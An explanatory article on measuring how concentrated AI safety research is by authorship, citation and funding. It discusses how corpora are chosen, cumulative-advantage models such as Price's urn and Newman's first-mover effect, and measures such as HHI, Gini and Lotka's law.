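# How concentrated AI safety research is, measured by authorship, citation and funding

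## Why people ask who writes, funds and is cited in AI safety

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make a model do what people intend, study the computations inside neural networks, and work on how companies and governments should manage the risks. There is no agreed definition of what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that even this plain definition fits poorly with how AI safety researchers and organizations tend to describe their work.

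Much AI safety research appears outside journals. In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues catalogued writing on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. They found 707 papers on arXiv, a server where authors post papers before or without peer review, 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 1,326 pieces on blogs and personal websites. The field has grown a great deal since then, so these numbers are old, but researchers still publish this way, and companies also post results on their own websites. The usual reason is speed. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the non-profit Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere.

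### The main actors

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do a good deal of safety research. The most often mentioned are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities house other groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, try to work at the companies' pace without their commercial constraints. Many newcomers enter through training programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years.

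The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors and directs their grants, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI is one of its many causes, alongside malaria, housing and farm animals. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its AI safety grants to 2015 and says it "jumpstarted" the field. The magazine Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

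### Three different claims

People who call AI safety research concentrated may mean that a few people and organizations write most of it, that a few companies receive most of the citations, or that one philanthropy pays for most of the work.

These claims are easy to confuse because a single paper can count towards all of them. Suppose a MATS trainee writes a paper with a mentor from Anthropic, and a grant from Coefficient Giving covers the trainee's stipend. The paper adds to the output of a well-known programme, every later citation of it can count towards Anthropic's total, and the stipend counts towards Coefficient Giving's funding.

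The claims are nevertheless independent of one another. Imagine a field in which twenty organizations, two of them companies, publish 100 papers in a year. Other authors cite those papers 1,000 times, and the research costs $10 million. The field could look like any of these:

| Invented field | Papers from the two most productive organizations | Citations to the two companies | Costs that the largest funder pays |
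| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose three fields each have twenty organizations. In field A, two university institutes publish 80 papers, mostly short, rarely cited notes, while the other eighteen organizations publish 20 in total. Each organization receives about 50 citations, and the field has many funders. In field B, all twenty organizations are equally productive, but two are companies whose ten papers everyone feels obliged to cite. In field C, papers and citations are spread evenly, so someone who looked only at those would see twenty independent centres, but sixteen of them depend on one foundation and would have to close or find new money if it stopped funding them.

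Authorship, citations and funding each need their own evidence of concentration, and concentration in each has different consequences. Authorship helps show how many people and places the field's output depends on, citations help show whose results other researchers use, and funding helps show who could stop the work.

### What bibliometrics can trace

Bibliometrics, the usual method for checking such claims, counts documents, their metadata and the citations that link them. *Introduction to Bibliometrics and Current Data Sources* traces the name to a 1969 paper by Alan Pritchard, and the practice to the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield's institute built in the 1960s. Analysts use bibliometric counts as proxies for influence and productivity, which nobody can observe directly, and argue that the counts track them.

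Four parts of a paper help measure how concentrated the research is. Author names show how many people write and how much each writes. Affiliations, the employers or universities listed under authors' names, connect papers to organizations. Reference lists show which work is cited, and acknowledgements often name the funders.

All four get weaker when research moves out of journals. Kirchner and colleagues list "Diffractor" among the most prolific writers, a pseudonym with 44 articles on the foundations of alignment and no public identity. Forum posts often carry a user name and no employer. The large citation databases, such as Web of Science and Scopus, index journal articles, conference papers and books, and some also index preprints, but they do not ordinarily cover forum posts. An analyst who relies on them will therefore miss a large part of what AI safety researchers write and read.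 Even a complete count of documents would leave things out. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats research papers as only one of four ways the field develops and passes on its ideas, alongside online community-building, forecasting and prize competitions.

Acknowledgements are the least reliable of the four. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) read by hand the acknowledgements of 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 with at least one author in Britain, and compared the results with two databases. Web of Science had funding information for about 93 percent of the papers that thanked a funder, and MEDLINE/PubMed, the main medical database, had it for less than half. Web of Science listed the funders wrongly in about 32 percent of cases, and MEDLINE/PubMed in about 75 percent.

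Custom also affects whether papers acknowledge funding. Earlier studies reviewed by Grassano and colleagues found funding acknowledgements in 94 percent of sampled papers in the biology journal *Cell* and 3 percent of those in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Biology's higher costs explain part of that gap, but reporting norms may explain part of it too. A paper without an acknowledgement may have had no grant, or its authors may have left the grant out. In AI safety, researchers at frontier labs draw a salary and usually have no outside grant to acknowledge, so counting acknowledgements captures philanthropic and public money but mostly misses what companies spend on their own staff. An author's affiliation is often the only sign of that spending.

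### Why a new field would tend to concentrate

Some concentration is to be expected in a young field because of cumulative advantage, in which those who already have recognition or money attract more of it.

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, starts from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work, both when they write a paper together and when they make the same discovery separately. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

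He then extended the idea from credit to resources. Proven research centres get far more resources than centres that have yet to prove themselves, and their prestige attracts the most promising students. In the figures he cites, six American universities awarded 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69 percent of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel prizes.

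Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), turned "success breeds success" into a probability model. Take an urn with one red ball and one black ball, and draw one. Red is a success: a paper gains a citation, say, or an author publishes again. Put the ball back and add another red one, so that the next success becomes more likely. Black adds nothing, and in the simplest version of the game it ends play for that urn. The chance of success is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n. Multiplying these chances together gives the share of urns that reach at least n successes:

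1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 urns, about 500 finish with no successes, 100 reach nine or more, and ten reach 99 or more. Every urn began with the same two balls, so the inequality comes entirely from early luck and the rule that amplifies it. A high share is therefore not, by itself, proof of merit or of a plot.

Price departed from Merton on one point. In the verse, those who have little lose it, but in Price's model a failure adds no black balls, so it does not make later failure more likely. He thought this suited publishing better, since not being cited is a non-event.

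Neither of them was writing about new fields in particular. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out what the same mechanism implies for a literature that starts from nothing. In his model each new paper cites m earlier ones on average, and the chance of citing a given paper is proportional to the citations it already has plus a constant r, which gives uncited papers a way in. Let t be a paper's place in the order of publication, close to 0 for the earliest and 1 for the latest. Its expected number of citations is then

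r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1), where α = 2 + r/m.

The predicted number of citations grows without limit as a paper's publication date approaches the start of its field. The first papers get cited because there is little else to cite, and those citations lead to more. Newman tested the prediction on 2,407 physics papers about networks from 1998 to 2008, a subject on which physicists had published almost nothing before the late 1990s. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the next tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08.

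The first-mover effect has limits. Some later papers on networks drew far more citations than the model predicts, and Newman found no first-mover effect at all among papers on adult neural stem cells, which he considered a branch of an older literature rather than a new field. AI safety could plausibly be either. Alignment theory developed largely outside computer science departments, from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Research on making image classifiers or language models robust to attack developed within machine learning and had many older papers to cite. The more of this robustness research a study counts as AI safety, the weaker the first-mover effect should be.

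Newman's result also concerns papers. It extends to organizations only if the early papers came from few places. In alignment they did, because for most of its first decade the field had one small institute and a handful of interested academics. Funding was similar. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Berger and Oehlsen recall that few philanthropists were working on the subject when the funder began making grants in 2015. Cumulative advantage is therefore a reason to expect concentration in authorship, citations and funding, but it doesn't predict how much.

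### The worry and the reply

One worry is that the field depends on a single donor. According to Transformer, public funding agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organizations in the field turn to private donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given sum. The same small group of donors funds many of the programmes that train new researchers. If the largest donor changed its priorities or had less money to give, many groups would be affected at once. Some critics think donors' preferences already influence which topics researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network) to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated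 with the company.

Another worry is that companies are studying their own products, which Transformer calls "checking their own homework". A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look. The employee added that researchers may never start a project if they expect trouble getting it cleared. If other researchers build mainly on what the companies release, that selection carries over into their work.

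The opposite view is that a small field naturally has few centres. Transformer, though critical, grants that close ties are unsurprising among a small pool of people who worked almost alone for close to a decade. The first funder was bound to provide a large share of the money for a while. The companies have the models, and much safety research is hard to do without access to them.

Merton offers some support for this side. He thought that ideas "heavily concentrated in the work of one man or one research group" tend to take on a structure sooner than thinly scattered ones, and that this makes a real difference to the advance of science. His example was Freud. Others had hit on many of the same ideas, but it took Freud to focus psychologists' attention on them. Merton also warned that when a famous name becomes an "idol of authority", it holds knowledge back.

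The two sides can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what they mean. If AI safety is concentrated because it is small and young, other fields of the same size and age should be about as concentrated, and concentration in AI safety should fall as more people and money arrive.

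## How studies decide which papers count as AI safety

To measure what share of AI safety research comes from a few places, analysts first have to decide which papers to count. The sets of papers they choose, called corpora, vary widely in size. One from 2024 has 80 papers, all from three companies. Another, covering 2018 to 2023, has about 45,000 and includes any paper that a trained classifier placed near the subject. A company with 40 papers would account for half of the first corpus and less than a thousandth of the second.

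Analysts have selected papers based on the organization that produced them, their topic, their citation links to known safety papers, or a combination of these.

### Choosing by organization

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research on making transformative AI (TAI) safe, partly to help donors assess organizations by what each has published. TAI is roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. To be included, an item had to be written for other researchers and motivated by the challenge of making TAI safe. Riedel and Deibel tried to find every conventionally published item from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with at least some explicit focus on TAI safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They found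 about 360. The database also has about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and papers from other organizations, but they didn't try to cover these completely.

Even in the part of Riedel and Deibel's database that was meant to be complete, the number of technical safety papers fell in 2020 at many organizations at once. They could not explain the drop, but suggested the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, or missing papers as possible causes. Papers could be missing because organizations often didn't yet know about their own researchers' latest work, and because many entries came from review articles, which could only list earlier papers.

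Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a much shorter list: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A paper from January 2022 to July 2024 qualified if one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author, and if it could help in developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. This gave 80 papers. The rule excludes unpublished research and research released in forms other than papers, and it can miss papers on which a company researcher is a later author. A coding error also left relevant papers out of the first version, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also selects papers by institution.

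### Choosing by topic

Another method is to search large databases for papers containing particular words, whoever wrote them. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a query for each of 13 topics and adjusted it until about 90 percent of a sample of the results looked relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't show how many relevant ones the query missed. For example, their query for value alignment required the word "ethics", so it missed technical alignment papers that never used the word. For adversarial robustness, the phrase "adversarial examples" was enough. They dropped verifiability as a topic because no query gave clean results.

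The corpus contained thousands of papers, 3,052 of them with the keyword "machine learning". The journals that contributed most to its technical side were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and its common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Much of it was probably applied machine learning by people who would not have called themselves AI safety researchers. The corpus is also out of date. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus up to June 2025 and found that about 82 percent of the publications came from the previous five years.

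The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a classifier instead of search terms. CSET staff labelled articles by whether they were about AI safety, revising the definition over several rounds, and ETO trained a model on their labels. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2 percent of all AI research. ETO calls its definition "very broad" and its figures estimates, because the model sometimes includes articles that aren't about AI safety. The count covers only articles with an English title and abstract, so it omits work published only in Chinese. ETO has since moved the period to 2019–2024 and given adversarial machine learning its own topic page, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

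The number of papers a study counts can change depending on whether it searches for keywords or judges what each paper is about. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did both. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers. A language model then read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and kept 6,442, a little over half.

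They added the language model because of how the keywords performed on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41 percent, probably in part because the list included terms as broad as "testing" and "validation". The ethics keywords caught 80 percent of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56 percent. Keywords were also less reliable for some conferences than for others. The model rejected about two thirds of the matches from conferences on natural language processing, but only 3 percent of those from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. When two people checked a sample of the model's decisions, they agreed with it about as closely as they agreed with each other. The corpus leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the 2025 proceedings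 of two major conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, which were not yet available.

A tracker published in 2026 uses a language model instead of keywords to classify papers by title and abstract. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the leading general machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class. The tracker excludes workshop papers, rejected papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, so its creators present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

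### Choosing by citation links

An analyst can also start with papers that are clearly about AI safety and follow their citations. One 2026 database, limited to papers since 2020, began with about 350 papers found by the language model Claude or taken from earlier lists. Its author then collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

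Its author acknowledges a bias towards the starting papers and poor coverage of blog posts and other work not on arXiv. Readers soon found that the database had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal that published early interpretability research, and lacked two papers from the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes.

CSET used citations differently in an earlier study. It sorted the scientific literature into clusters of papers linked by citations and selected whole clusters that dealt with robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). The study therefore included papers by cluster rather than individually, and it left out safety work outside those three areas.

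### Combining methods

Some corpora build on older ones and keep their gaps. Kirchner and colleagues took nearly everything on the Alignment Forum, but for arXiv they extended Riedel and Deibel's list with other bibliographies, a newsletter and papers they had come across themselves. In the resulting corpus, the number of arXiv papers seemed to collapse after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising.

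They suspected they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other AI papers that the alignment papers cited. When given one paper of each kind, it ranked the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it over arXiv's AI section and added the papers that scored above 75 percent. With these papers included, the collapse disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of forum posts. Missing papers may also have caused the unexplained 2020 drop in Riedel and Deibel's data, though nobody seems to have checked. One weakness of this method is that a classifier trained on a list favors papers similar to those already on it.

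For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for records containing an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with building, running or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed any paper that was not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or had no use outside one narrow application. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

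In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later expanded this collection to 1,780 papers, retrieved up to July 2025. The additions came from 35 labs and individual researchers named in earlier surveys, and included preprints from their websites. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, METR, Redwood Research and groups at Tsinghua University. If all 383 of the older papers stayed in, nearly four fifths of the new corpus came through that list. The corpus still contains no forum posts. The 1,775 AI ethics papers used for comparison were much easier to collect because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took everything published at two ethics conferences. They could not do the same for AI safety, which has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

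### Growth at the large conferences

The conference tracker applies one rule to every year, which makes it the best of these corpora for measuring growth.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | As a share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
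| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. The conferences grew more than fourfold, and safety's share of their papers grew about 25-fold. The 2026 count leaves out NeurIPS but is already well above the 2025 total for all three conferences.

The figure of 111 is only a rough guide, because a handful of extra papers in 2019 would change it a lot. The definition also dates from 2026 and may fit recent vocabulary better than that of 2019. These problems are much less likely to explain the rise from 101 papers to 999 in three years. ETO's broader corpus grew more slowly, by 312 percent (about fourfold) from 2018 to 2023, while the tracker shows an elevenfold rise from 2019 to 2023. One likely reason is that ETO's definition includes older kinds of research that were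 already sizeable in 2018.

Two conferences in 2026 accepted more safety papers than there were items of every kind in Riedel and Deibel's database, so the corpora from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest.

### How the choice of papers changes the concentration

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 papers, an analyst lists 17 organizations and collects only the 300 papers they wrote. One listed institute wrote 60 papers, which is 6 percent of the field but 20 percent of the collection. The combined share of the 17 organizations rises from 30 percent to 100 percent.

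In general, if the corpus contains every paper from the listed organizations and nothing else, each organization's share comes out as

share in the corpus = share in the field ÷ fraction of the field that the corpus covers

At the three machine-learning conferences, only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organization or funder that the tracker followed. A corpus of only those 600 papers would overstate each listed organization's share nearly fourfold. An unlisted university would appear only when it had worked with a listed organization, so it would seem to depend on that organization. Comparisons among the listed organizations would still be valid, because all their shares would be inflated by the same factor. Riedel and Deibel wanted those comparisons for donors.

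A corpus of conference papers leaves out posts, reports and preprints. If safety organizations put more of their work into these formats than universities do, the corpus understates the organizations' share of the research.

When a study finds papers by following citations, the bias depends on the direction it follows them. Using the starting papers' reference lists makes the study more likely to include works that many of those papers cite, and it leaves out any work that none of them cites. Searching for newer papers that cite the starting ones, as the 2026 database did, favours authors who read and cite the same works as whoever chose the starting papers.

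Requiring a minimum number of citations to the starting list amplifies this second bias. Suppose two groups of safety researchers write papers that each cite ten works from their own group's literature, and the starting list covers 30 percent of what the first group cites and 5 percent of what the second group cites. If each citation is an independent draw, the chance that a paper cites at least three works on the list is 62 percent in the first group and about 1 percent in the second. The list covers six times as much of the first group's citations, but that group's papers are more than fifty times as likely to meet the threshold.

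Selecting papers by their citations also builds in some concentration of citations. If about 3,000 papers are in the database because each cites at least three of 350 others, the selection rule alone ensures that those 350 have at least 9,000 citations, or about 26 each on average. Roytburg and Miller, who studied collaboration between researchers, used only conference proceedings, partly because they expected that gathering papers through a network would distort an analysis of that network.

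Widening the topic has the opposite effect. Suppose the analyst of the imaginary field also counts all research on robustness and explainability, raising the total from 1,000 papers to 10,000. The institute with 60 papers might gain another 40, but its share would still fall from 6 percent to 1 percent, because most of the added papers come from university groups around the world. The works on a starting list would also become less prominent, since few of the added papers are likely to cite them.

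A broad corpus can still be more concentrated than a narrow one when measured by citations. Riedel and Deibel noticed that papers on the edge of their subject, such as those on autonomous vehicles or the interpretability of deep learning, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts. Including a few hundred such papers could spread authorship across many more universities while concentrating most of the citations in a handful of famous papers.

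### Robustness, interpretability and fairness

The hardest papers to classify are those that could make AI safer but people also write for other reasons. CSET calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", and the corpora treat three borderline topics quite differently.

| Corpus | Adversarial robustness | General interpretability | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riedel and Deibel | Only if the safety of transformative AI is the motive | Same condition | Same condition |
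| Juric and colleagues | Any paper with the phrase "adversarial examples" | Any paper that also mentions "artificial intelligence" | Included if the paper mentions ethics |
| CSET | Included | Included | Not among its three areas |
| Roytburg and Miller | Included | Included | Counted as ethics |
| Conference tracker | Included, 298 papers | Included, 657 papers, but explainability is in another class | In another class |
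| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Included if safety is a stated motive | Same condition | Mostly in the ethics corpus |

Whether adversarial robustness research counts as AI safety can depend on whether a study judges papers by topic or by motive. Juric and colleagues would count a paper on protecting a road-sign classifier from stickers that make it misread a stop sign, provided the paper used the right phrase. Riedel and Deibel would ask whether concern about transformative AI lay behind the work. When readers asked for papers by Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher now at the Center for AI Safety, one of the two compilers called them "very borderline", on the grounds that such work would still happen if nobody were motivated by transformative AI. The compilers added the papers for the time being but expected to drop them later.

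Interpretability affects the totals most because it is the largest topic in the conference tracker. Some of this research aims to explain automated decisions to people, and some, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh associate the first kind mainly with AI ethics and the second with AI safety, but both fields use methods such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced the output. The tracker splits interpretability between two classes, and its makers admit that the line between them is fuzzy. A stricter definition that excluded all interpretability and adversarial robustness papers would cut the tracker's count of safety papers by 41 percent, from 2,328 to 1,373.

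Most of the newer corpora treat fairness as part of AI ethics. A paper on hiring algorithms is easy to classify this way, but a method that stops a chatbot from producing racist text is harder to place. In the instructions for their language model, Roytburg and Miller gave reducing harmful output as an example of safety and bias in hiring as an example of ethics, so a paper on the chatbot method could count as either. About 9 percent of their final corpus matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

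A test of motive seems closer to what most people mean by a field, but it is harder to apply. A model given only titles and abstracts can't identify a motive unless the authors mention it there, and they can easily add a sentence about safety. People at safety organizations are probably the most likely to add one, so a test of motive may also select by organization and raise those organizations' shares in the same way. Readers who prefer another boundary can redraw it for the two most recent collections, because the conference tracker and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have both published their labelled papers.

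## How concentration is calculated

Analysts using the same corpus can report different levels of concentration, and sometimes opposite trends, if they use different formulas, divide credit for joint papers differently, or disagree about whether to include uncited work.

All the formulas use shares. In a corpus with n authors, s₁ is the fraction of the papers that the most productive author wrote, s₂ is the fraction that the second most productive wrote, and so on down to sₙ. The same formulas apply to shares of citations or money, and to organizations or funders instead of authors.

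### Four measures of one small field

In a hypothetical field, ten authors who never write together have written 30, 20, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 papers, 100 in all.

The simplest measure is the top-k share:

top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The top-3 share here is 62 percent. Calculating it requires only the three largest counts and the total, which helps when data on the other authors are poor. But the share doesn't reflect how papers are divided among the top three. It would still be 62 percent if they had written 40, 12 and 10 papers, even though one author would then be far ahead.

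The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses every author's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI for the ten authors is 0.170. That is the chance that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same author. Because the shares are squared, authors with large shares account for most of the total. The top author contributes 0.09, and the bottom five together contribute 0.009. If the top three authors had 40, 12 and 10 papers, the HHI would be 0.210.

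Economists use the HHI to measure how concentrated markets are, often calculating it from percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies it by 10,000. Latreille and Mackley report in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms* that American merger guidelines treat values below 1,000 as low and above 1,800 as high, or 0.10 and 0.18 on the scale used here. Regulators chose those limits to assess competition between firms, and there is no obvious reason they should suit a research field.

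The effective number is easier to picture:

effective number = 1 / HHI

The effective number is 5.9 for the invented field, so output is about as concentrated among its ten authors as it would be among six equally productive ones. One very large holder keeps the effective number low, however many others there are. If one holder has half of the total, the HHI is at least 0.25, so the effective number is at most four.

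The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the holders:

Gini = 1 + 1/n − (2/n) × (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ)

The Gini coefficient is 0.43. It is the average difference in number of papers between two authors picked at random, allowing the same one twice, divided by twice the mean. Here the average difference is 8.6 papers and the mean is ten, which gives 8.6 / 20 = 0.43. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount. When one holder has everything, it is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of holders, so it cannot go above 0.9 with ten authors and gets close to 1 only in large groups.

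*From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025), a study of citations to preprints and journals, warns that very different fields can have the same Gini. The Gini is 0.4 if one author writes 45 papers and nine others write five each, and also if five authors write 18 papers each and five write two each. The largest share held by one author is 50 percent in the first field and 18 percent in the second, and the effective numbers of authors are 3.6 and 6.1.

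### What twenty newcomers do to the figures

Twenty people now join the field of ten and publish one paper each, while the original authors' counts stay the same.

| Measure | Ten authors, 100 papers | Thirty authors, 120 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 share | 30% | 25% |
| Top-3 share | 62% | 52% |
| Share of the top tenth of authors | 30% (one author) | 52% (three authors) |
| HHI | 0.170 | 0.119 |
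| Effective number | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The field has become less concentrated as measured by the top-3 share or the HHI, but inequality has risen sharply as measured by the Gini. Both results are correct. The three leading authors now account for a smaller share of the output, but they have far more papers than a typical author, who has only one.

Even two top shares can move in opposite directions. The top three authors' share fell by ten points, while the top tenth's share rose by 22 points, because a tenth of the field used to be one person and is now three. If a field has grown, any study that reports the share of "the top 1 percent" over time is comparing groups of different sizes.

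The measures disagree because they treat the number of holders differently. *Industrial Concentration*, an encyclopedia article, explains this with two curves. A concentration curve plots the cumulative share, starting from the largest holder, against the number of holders counted, so its shape reflects both how many holders there are and how unequal their shares are. A Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share against the fraction of holders instead, usually starting from the smallest, which removes the effect of their number. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the straight line for perfect equality.

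Economists have argued about which behaviour is right. In 1977, Hannah and Kay proposed criteria for a good concentration measure, including that it should fall when small firms enter. The HHI meets this criterion in the invented field, but the Gini does not. In *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm* (2013), Du Pisanie tested many measures on invented markets and found that the HHI met the criteria, while the Gini and the top-k share sometimes failed. He concluded that researchers should disregard or redo studies based on the unreliable measures.

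The Gini coefficient is a reasonable measure of how unevenly research is spread among everyone taking part, but not of how many places a field depends on. The choice of measure matters a great deal in AI safety because the number of papers has grown so fast that many authors must be newcomers. Their arrival should lower the top-k share and raise the Gini, even if established researchers carry on exactly as before.

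### Lotka's law

The numbers of papers per author in real fields are usually more lopsided than in the invented one. Alfred Lotka described the pattern in 1926. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, went back over his data: 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, and 1,325 physicists in a chronicle of their subject up to 1900. Lotka found that

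number of authors with x papers = C / x^a

where C is the number of authors with one paper and the exponent a was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He rounded it to 2. A quarter as many authors then have two papers as have one, and a ninth as many have three. About 61 percent of all authors have one paper, 15 percent have two and 7 percent have three.

Price's urn model gives nearly the same curve. A share 1/(n + 1) of his urns reach at least n successes, so a share 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) finish with exactly n. For large n, this second share is close to 1/n².

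A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Authors with x papers each have written x × C/x² = C/x papers between them, which shrinks slowly as x grows. In a large field where nobody has more than 99 papers, authors with ten or more make up 6 percent of all authors and have written 45 percent of the papers. If the maximum is instead 999 papers, authors with 100 or more make up only about half a percent of all authors but have written 31 percent of the papers. The concentration therefore depends heavily on the largest number of papers anyone has written, and there are very few authors near that maximum to count.

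One of the chemists in Lotka's data, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 works, but Lotka fitted his curve only to those with 30 works or fewer. This left out about 17 percent of the chemists' works. Bensman and Smolinsky criticize this cutoff and his method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, which statisticians now consider unreliable.

Later tests of Lotka's law have given mixed results. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reviews several, including a good fit for dentistry and a poor one for nutrition research in Bangladesh. The exponent also varies. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) found 2.54 for South African research on coronary artery disease, which implies that about 75 percent of authors have a single paper. The law is best used as a rough guide to what is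 normal. For example, a field in which 60 percent of authors have written only one paper is not unusual.

Citation counts are heavy-tailed too, so most of an organization's total may come from one paper. If a lab has 50 papers, of which 49 have 20 citations each and one has 3,000, that one paper accounts for about three quarters of the lab's 3,980 citations. If an analyst decides that the paper is about machine learning in general and drops it from the corpus, the lab's total falls to 980.

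### Who gets the credit for a joint paper

Most papers have several authors, so analysts need a rule for dividing the credit. For example, a paper might have a first author at a university, who led the work, second and third authors at a company, and a fourth at a non-profit.

| Rule | University | Company | Non-profit | Total credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
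| Fractional counting by organization | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Primary attribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the paper has 120 citations, the company gets 120, 40, 60 or none of them, depending on the rule.

Whole counting shows how often an organization takes part. Its totals can add up to more than the number of papers. In this one-paper corpus, the company and the other two organizations each appear on 100 percent of the papers. To calculate an HHI, an analyst must first divide each organization's count by the total of three credits. Whole counting also affects citation measures, because joint papers tend to be cited more than others. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which describes a ranking of universities, notes that whole counting includes these papers several times, and prefers fractional counting for comparing universities.

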